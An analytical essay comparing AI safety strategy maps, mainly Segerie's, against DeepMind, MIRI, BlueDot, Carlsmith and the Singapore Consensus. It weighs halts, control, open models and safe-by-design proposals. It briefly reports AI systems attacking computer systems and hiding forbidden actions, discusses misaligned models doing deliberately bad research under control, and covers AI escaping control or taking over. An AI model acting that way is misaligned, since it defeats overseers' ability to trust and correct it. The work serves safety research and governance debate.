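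Anthropic argues that AI should take over well-specified problems like this one and leave the vaguer ones to people. Anthropic reports that in a follow-up, it had Claude train models to do better on public tests for deception, flattery and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Clear scores make such work safer to automate because errors of judgement are harder to mistake for success. But alignment research has few trustworthy scores and capabilities research has many, so automation may help capabilities more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question that needs better data.

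The evidence on capabilities is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

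These statements are less contradictory than they seem. If coding takes up a fifth of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long, because the rest of the work is no faster. AI can therefore do a large share of the work without speeding up research much, until it also takes over the slower parts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its warning thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027.

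### Safe-by-design systems

Segerie's next group of proposals would replace today's neural networks with systems that developers can understand from the start. In the Open Agency Architecture, proposed by David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), future language models would first write a very detailed simulation of the world. People would then define what must never happen in it. Finally, developers would train an AI inside the simulation and use formal verification, a mathematical proof about how a system behaves, to guarantee that the AI stays within those limits.

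Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would also require proofs of the surrounding infrastructure. In their plan, an AI is "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A simple checker tests the proof before the program runs. People would not have to trust or even understand whoever wrote the program, so a superintelligence could write it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips that run only proven programs.

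Neither plan has yet produced an alternative to large language models. Davidad led a programme to develop his at ARIA, a British government research agency, but the leading systems of December 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still neural networks.

One part of both plans has become much easier because AI can now find difficult proofs. In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs, and human experts have since understood it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

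Researchers would still have to state the right theorem. Mathematicians can define a quantum computer exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of harm to people, or a complete model of the world in which it might occur. If Davidad's simulation left out a way for a disease to spread, an AI could satisfy every proof and still cause an epidemic. The proposals look more promising for narrow uses, such as proving that a chip will not run unauthorised programs.

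### The argument for waiting

If none of these strategies is ready in time, Segerie's remaining one is for countries to agree not to build models that pose extreme risks until there is consensus on how to control them. He argues that present methods may not align a superintelligence, that failure would be irreversible, that waiting lowers the risk, and that humanity has decided against technologies before.

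The doubt about present methods is well founded, although current models give some reason for hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. These incidents show that developers cannot yet rule out serious misbehaviour in systems much weaker than a superintelligence. That is enough to support this premise, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be hostile.

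Whether an AI failure could be reversed depends on how it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs. If such a conflict were sudden, people would not get a second chance. If several systems of similar strength gradually gained influence, people might have time to correct mistakes. Some would not call the result a catastrophe. Segerie mentions Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, who compare AI taking over the economy to a child growing up and doing the same.

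The weakest premise is that waiting lowers the risk. Time helps only if people use it for safety, and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team suggests that they may not. If a few careful companies stopped alone, the makers of open-weight models would catch up within months. A worldwide halt would avoid that, but it could slow alignment research, which needs capable models to study and, under the Superalignment plan, to conduct the research itself. Waiting is therefore most useful if researchers can keep working with existing models.

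Segerie cites human cloning as a technology that humanity has declined to pursue. It disproves what he calls "the myth of inevitability", the idea that people must build whatever they can. But a cloned person gives no country an advantage over its rivals, and few people would pay for one, while more than a billion people already use AI. Biological weapons are a better comparison, because states banned them in 1972 despite their military value. The Soviet Union signed that ban and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspections to detect. An agreement on AI would need a way to detect violations.

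Even if all four premises hold, waiting has a cost. Segerie notes that superintelligence might cure cancer and heart disease, and asks for a public, democratic decision about the trade-off. An invented example shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of losing everything, and that a five-year wait would cut this to 10%. Building now then has an expected value of 80% of a good future. Waiting gives 90%, minus the cost of delay. If each year's delay costs a fraction *d* of the future's value, waiting is better when

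0.9 × (1 − 5*d*) > 0.8,

which means when *d* is less than about 2.2%. The result depends heavily on how much the wait reduces the risk:

| Risk now | Risk after five years | Waiting pays if a year's delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 19% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Leike once put the probability of doom at between 10% and 90%, a range too wide to settle which row applies.

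How much is lost by delay depends on whose future counts. If humanity could flourish for millions of years, losing one year matters very little. For someone who counts only people alive today, the loss is greater, because about 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from its first day, a five-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to below about 17%. Waiting can therefore be justified without enormous concern for future generations, provided it reduces the risk enough.

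### Specialised tools and general models

Segerie also recommends specialised AI systems that do not act on their own, for medicine, weather forecasting and materials science, so that people would give up even less by waiting. They would get many of the benefits without building a superintelligence.

Hurricane forecasting supports Segerie's argument, because a specialised weather model can be useful without being able to plan a takeover. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's specialised model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

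Segerie's example from mathematics was AlphaGeometry, a specialised program that he credited with reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although it could only do geometry. General models have since gone much further. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The same model also deciphers historical letters.

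Giving up more general AI would therefore mean losing more benefits than Segerie suggested in 2024, at least in fields where broad reasoning matters more than a large set of measurements. A ban on training stronger models would be easier to accept than a restriction to specialised tools, because people would keep the general models they already have, which can do much of this work.

### From a shutdown to a slower pace

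The most drastic policy on the map is Yudkowsky's 2023 call to "shut it all down". He wanted to close all large GPU clusters, stop all large training runs, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over time, because as training methods became more efficient, dangerous models would need less computing power. Governments and militaries would not be exempt.

MIRI has since turned this idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to detect violations. People could keep using today's AI applications. The draft makes verification central to avoid the weakness of the biological weapons ban, but MIRI admits that the political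 will is missing.

Segerie himself has campaigned for something narrower, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he announced in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. One suggested limit would ban AI that copies or improves itself without human permission. Red lines should be easier to agree on than a shutdown, since countries only have to name what they all fear. However, a model may have a forbidden ability before anyone tests for it, so developers would have to stop before their models get close to a red line.

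In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible before anyone had to decide on one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed firmer rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He would let the government block risky training, and he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

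| Proposal | What it would restrict | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's shutdown | All large training runs and GPU clusters | Indefinitely |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead safely |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Specified dangerous uses and behaviours | Permanently |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it would develop the means to slow down | Left open |
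| Amodei's plan | Risky training, and the use of much stronger models to build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each such model |

By the earlier calculation, Amodei's 90-day wait would sacrifice less than 0.2% of the future's value for someone who counts only people alive today, so it would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk by about 0.15 percentage points. Ninety days is enough time to test a model and perhaps repair it, but not to invent a new way of building one. Amodei's plan therefore suits a world in which developers roughly know how to align AI and need time to check their work. Yudkowsky thinks they don't know how, and if he is right, a short wait before each new model would only postpone the failure.

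## The futures the map assumes, and how other maps differ

Segerie gives no dates, order or probabilities of success for his strategies, but they rest on different expectations about who will build the most capable AI and who will be able to use it. Grouping the strategies by those expectations gives three futures. These futures are a reconstruction, and Segerie might divide them differently.

### A few guarded developers

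In the first future, a few companies or one government project build the strongest models and keep the weights on their own servers. They don't yet know how to align a superintelligence, so they use their best AI systems to research the problem. They keep these systems under AI control, and monitors read the systems' written reasoning. If the research succeeds, they build an aligned superintelligence. This future combines monitored APIs, control, transparent thoughts, automated alignment research and organisational safety.

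The developers need a long enough lead to finish the research. Segerie quotes a definition of "transformatively useful" AI as AI that speeds up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps 30. A developer with a six-month lead in such AI could do 15 years' worth of research at the old pace, or one year's worth if the factor were only two.

Control also seems unlikely to deliver the research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses "bootstrapping", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. A misaligned system could do bad work on purpose, and people may not notice the flaws in research that is new to them. The DeepMind team therefore expects bootstrapping to work only with aligned models and relies on control only to prevent severe harm. Developers may have to solve a good part of the alignment problem themselves before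 they can hand the rest to AI.

They would also have to stay in charge. In the discussion of his essay *The Three Filters*, Alex Amadori argues that the government would take over the project whatever the company intended. A company could avoid this only if some insight let it build superintelligence very quickly, with few employees and little computing power. Amadori thinks that would be even worse, because safety research depends more on human researchers than capabilities research does, and such a company would have very few researchers.

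In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team consider a version run by the US government. They list seven challenges for such a project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing an authoritarian seizure of power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would meet all seven only 48% of the time. In practice the challenges are linked. A long lead, for example, would also leave more time for safety.

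### Open models and strong defenses

In the second future, capable models spread to everyone and society survives because its defenses improve fast enough. Its strategies are defense acceleration, laws against harmful uses, and open development, which Segerie recommends as a way to prevent value lock-in. This future doesn't require anyone to guard a secret for years or trust a single company, but defenders must keep up with every serious kind of attack, and society must survive each new attack until there is a defense against it.

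This is most likely to fail in biology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defense acceleration because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". Its recommended defenses include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works no matter who has the model, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to remove from an open model. Filtering works only if the developer does it before release, so even this future needs some control over developers.

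Defenses against criminals may not stop a misaligned superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an extreme case in which a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into such a system, and attack is much easier than defense. He warns against planning mainly for this case, because doing so would favor highly coercive global government. But if the strongest models spread within a year, a milder version is hard to avoid, because some people will run badly aligned models. Either alignment has to be easy, or well-aligned systems have to keep the others in check, but Segerie doesn't discuss how they would do so.

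People could also lose influence without any attack, if companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. Better security would not help with that. Casper and Mindermann suggest new institutions for AI agents, such as reputation systems and ways to enforce contracts between them, but say it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

### An agreement to wait

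In the third future, states agree not to build superintelligence for now. People use specialised tools and perhaps the general models they already have, while researchers look for safer foundations. Superintelligence comes later, perhaps as a safe-by-design system, or never. This future combines world coordination, temporary halts, limits on copying powerful systems and the safe-by-design proposals.

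The states would need a way to detect cheating and a test for when to start again. Barnett and Scher think reaching the necessary understanding could take decades. The agreement would then have to outlast many governments, and enforcing it would get harder as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a cap on training would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to keep that model out of reach. Inspectors would start with a few huge data centres and end up checking computers that are much more ordinary. The agreement might therefore also have to restrict research on training methods, which is harder to monitor than chips.

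*Foundational Beliefs* (2026) objects that many safety strategies assume an idealised government instead of the actual one, and cites the conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic. This is a serious objection to an agreement to wait, but it applies equally to the guarded developers if Amadori is right that the state would take over their project.

### Which strategies fit together

| Strategy | Guarded developers | Open models | Agreement to wait |
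|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Safety culture and organisational safety | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Defensive technology | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Laws against harmful uses | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Monitored APIs for the strongest models | Essential | Excluded | Fits, for existing models |
| Open release of the strongest models | Excluded | Essential | Excluded |
| Ever stronger AI for alignment research | Essential | Fits | Excluded |
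| Worldwide halt | Excluded | Excluded | Essential |

The technology of defense acceleration, such as faster software repair, is useful in all three futures, but the open release that often goes with it is not useful in all of them.

The exclusions apply only to the same models at the same time. Developers can publish older models while they guard the newest, and states could agree to a halt after a developer guarding its models reports something alarming. The order matters, though, because publishing weights, unlike a halt, can't be undone.

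Some proposals combine features of these futures. *CV Segerie 2026* lists a blueprint for multinational development of advanced AI that Segerie wrote in 2025 with Yoshua Bengio and others. Such a project would guard its models, as in the first future, but depend on cooperation between states, as in the third.

### How others divide the field

DeepMind's researchers classify risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In *misuse*, the user does. In *misalignment*, the AI system does, and it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. In a *mistake*, nobody does. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from many people, organisations or AI systems acting together, so changing one of them would not have prevented the harm.

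This classification groups risks by their remedies. Loss of control falls under three of the headings, depending on whether a person sets an AI loose on purpose, the AI escapes by itself, or society gradually gives up control. The researchers also use "knowingly" so broadly that a model's learned "instinctive" bias counts as misalignment, whereas Segerie puts bias under systemic risks.

They wrote for a company that may need to protect a powerful model at short notice, so they prefer methods that fit into current training. They propose solutions only for misuse and misalignment. They argue that ordinary testing should handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. They also leave out superintelligence and governance, although they call governance at least as important as the technical work.

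The DeepMind team's approach depends on being able to test its methods on each generation of models and correct them. The team expects this to be possible because it assumes there will be no large jumps in ability unless developers greatly increase computing power or research effort. Segerie does not share this assumption, and he calls iterative improvement naive partly because a model might suddenly cross a dangerous threshold. The team acknowledges that even if it is right, progress could be smooth relative to computing power and still very fast in calendar time.

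Barnett and Scher classify the courses that governments could take, mainly for the US national security community and researchers in AI governance. They attach about 400 research questions, and they give little space to how alignment methods work. Their ratings cover four risks:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
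| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The threat of sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence strategy proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which Segerie's 2024 map lacks.

In this table the halt does at least as well as every alternative on every risk, so a reader who accepts the ratings should prefer it, whether they worry most about extinction, war or dictatorship. But the ratings only describe each course once the world is on it. They leave out the chance of getting there, which someone deciding where to spend a career or a grant also needs to know. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks.

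Adam Jones approached the subject from that person's side. For BlueDot Impact (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, he read more than 50 plans and interviewed over ten researchers. He describes seven routes to success:

1. An international coalition builds advanced AI first and does so safely.
2. States agree not to build dangerous AI and enforce the agreement.
3. States deter one another with threats or sabotage.
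4. Responsible companies or a government project in one country get there first.
5. Society becomes resilient enough to withstand powerful AI.
6. People muddle through with many useful measures and no overall theory.
7. Several of these routes work together.

Jones favours the last. For example, enforced limits would give careful developers more time, and society could then withstand the few threats that got through. Different routes also need different people, such as engineers, diplomats and entrepreneurs. He doesn't estimate how likely each route is to succeed or explain the technical methods in detail.

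Some of the routes can work against each other. Jones thinks strong domestic AI gives a country diplomatic leverage, but a rival that sees the country racing ahead may race harder instead of negotiating. Diversification protects against a wrong forecast only if the efforts do not cancel each other out.

Carlsmith sorts the abilities a civilisation needs to avoid losing control of AI into three kinds. *Safety progress* raises the level of AI capability that developers can reach safely. They use *risk evaluation* to find that level and *capability restraint* to avoid going beyond it. He writes for people thinking about the whole problem and concentrates on loss of control. He gives misuse little attention, though he thinks the model could extend to other dangers.

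In Carlsmith's terms, Segerie's map includes plenty of safety progress and capability restraint but much less risk evaluation. It treats testing for dangerous abilities as a step within monitored APIs and control, and the Atlas covers such testing in a separate chapter. But all three futures depend on this testing, because someone has to judge when a model is too dangerous to release, use or train.

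Casper and Mindermann divide research into four areas: risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, control after a system has been built, and societal resilience. They group research mainly by when it applies, so one area can help against both criminals and misaligned AI. Resilience became a separate area only in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Researchers from American and Chinese companies now agree that control and societal defense are priorities, while Segerie's 2024 map presented them as two strategies among many. Their report is meant to guide funders, developers and policymakers, but it leaves out research on policy itself.

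### One measure on every map

An international halt to training the largest models shows how much these choices matter. To verify a halt, states would need to know what other countries were using their chips for. Casper and Mindermann describe hardware that could produce trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and how much. Inspectors could check these statements without seeing the model, so companies could keep their secrets. Engineers still have to make such tools efficient and build them into existing data centres.

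| Map | Where the halt belongs | Its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Segerie | World coordination, and again under governance | One option among many |
| Google DeepMind | Nowhere, since governance is out of scope | Not assessed |
| Barnett and Scher | "Off switch and halt" | Favoured, but incomplete |
| BlueDot Impact | Agreed and enforced limits | One route, best combined with others |
| Carlsmith | Capability restraint | A stage on the way |
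| Casper and Mindermann | Only its verification tools, under control and monitoring | A research topic |

The halt is the same in every row. DeepMind's researchers leave it out because a company can't impose a halt on its rivals, and they note that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless competitor races ahead. That is a good reason to make a halt international, so the omission isn't evidence against a halt.

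Even Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, call it "not a complete strategy". Carlsmith helps explain why by distinguishing "victory", in which people avoid losing control and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, from "costly non-failure", in which they avoid losing control but give up some of those benefits. A permanent halt could achieve only costly non-failure, and a temporary one needs a next step. As Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders, their next step is to improve human researchers, for example by copying human minds into computers. Segerie's would more likely be a safe-by-design system, so people can campaign for the same halt but disagree about what it is for.

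### A catalogue or a plan

Segerie's map is a catalogue of tools that readers can choose from. A plan would also rank the tools, set the order in which to use them, and specify what to give up.

A catalogue is useful to people with very different jobs, and it stays useful if one forecast is wrong. It also lets people cooperate without settling every dispute. Contributors to the Singapore report agreed on a list of research topics, though not all agreed on how to prioritise it.

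The case for a plan is that money, researchers and political attention are limited, and some of the tools can't be used together. Gaps are also easy to miss in a catalogue. Amadori argues that a plan for survival has to deal with all the most likely ways AI could destroy the world. Segerie's map has an entry for each kind of risk, but a reader can't adopt every entry, and each of the three futures leaves some risk poorly covered. Carlsmith complains that many approaches amount to accepting death if alignment turns out to be hard.

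Ranking the tools requires a view on how hard it is. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of avoiding failure by taking each possible version of the problem, multiplying its probability by the chance of coping with it, and adding up the results:

P(no failure) = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of one version and *c* the chance of coping with it. Suppose the problem has a 30% chance of being easy, 40% of being moderate and 30% of being hard, and that civilisation would cope in 95%, 50% and 5% of these cases. The overall chance is then 50%. Now suppose that better AI control would raise the moderate figure from 50% to 70%, while a halt would raise the hard figure from 5% to 40%:

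| Beliefs about the problem (easy / moderate / hard) | With neither | With better control | With a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 50% | 58% | 60.5% |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 59% | 71% | 62.5% |

As these invented numbers show, two people can agree exactly on what each tool does and still rank the tools differently. That partly excuses Segerie for not ranking his strategies, since researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. But he could still have said which strategies make sense under which beliefs.

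Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "off switch" (the technology, laws and institutions that would make a halt possible) and to use it when there is enough political will. Chip monitoring and treaties take years to prepare, so even people who think the problem is probably moderate have a reason to start on them, in case they are wrong. The main risk is that whoever controls the switch could use it against rivals.
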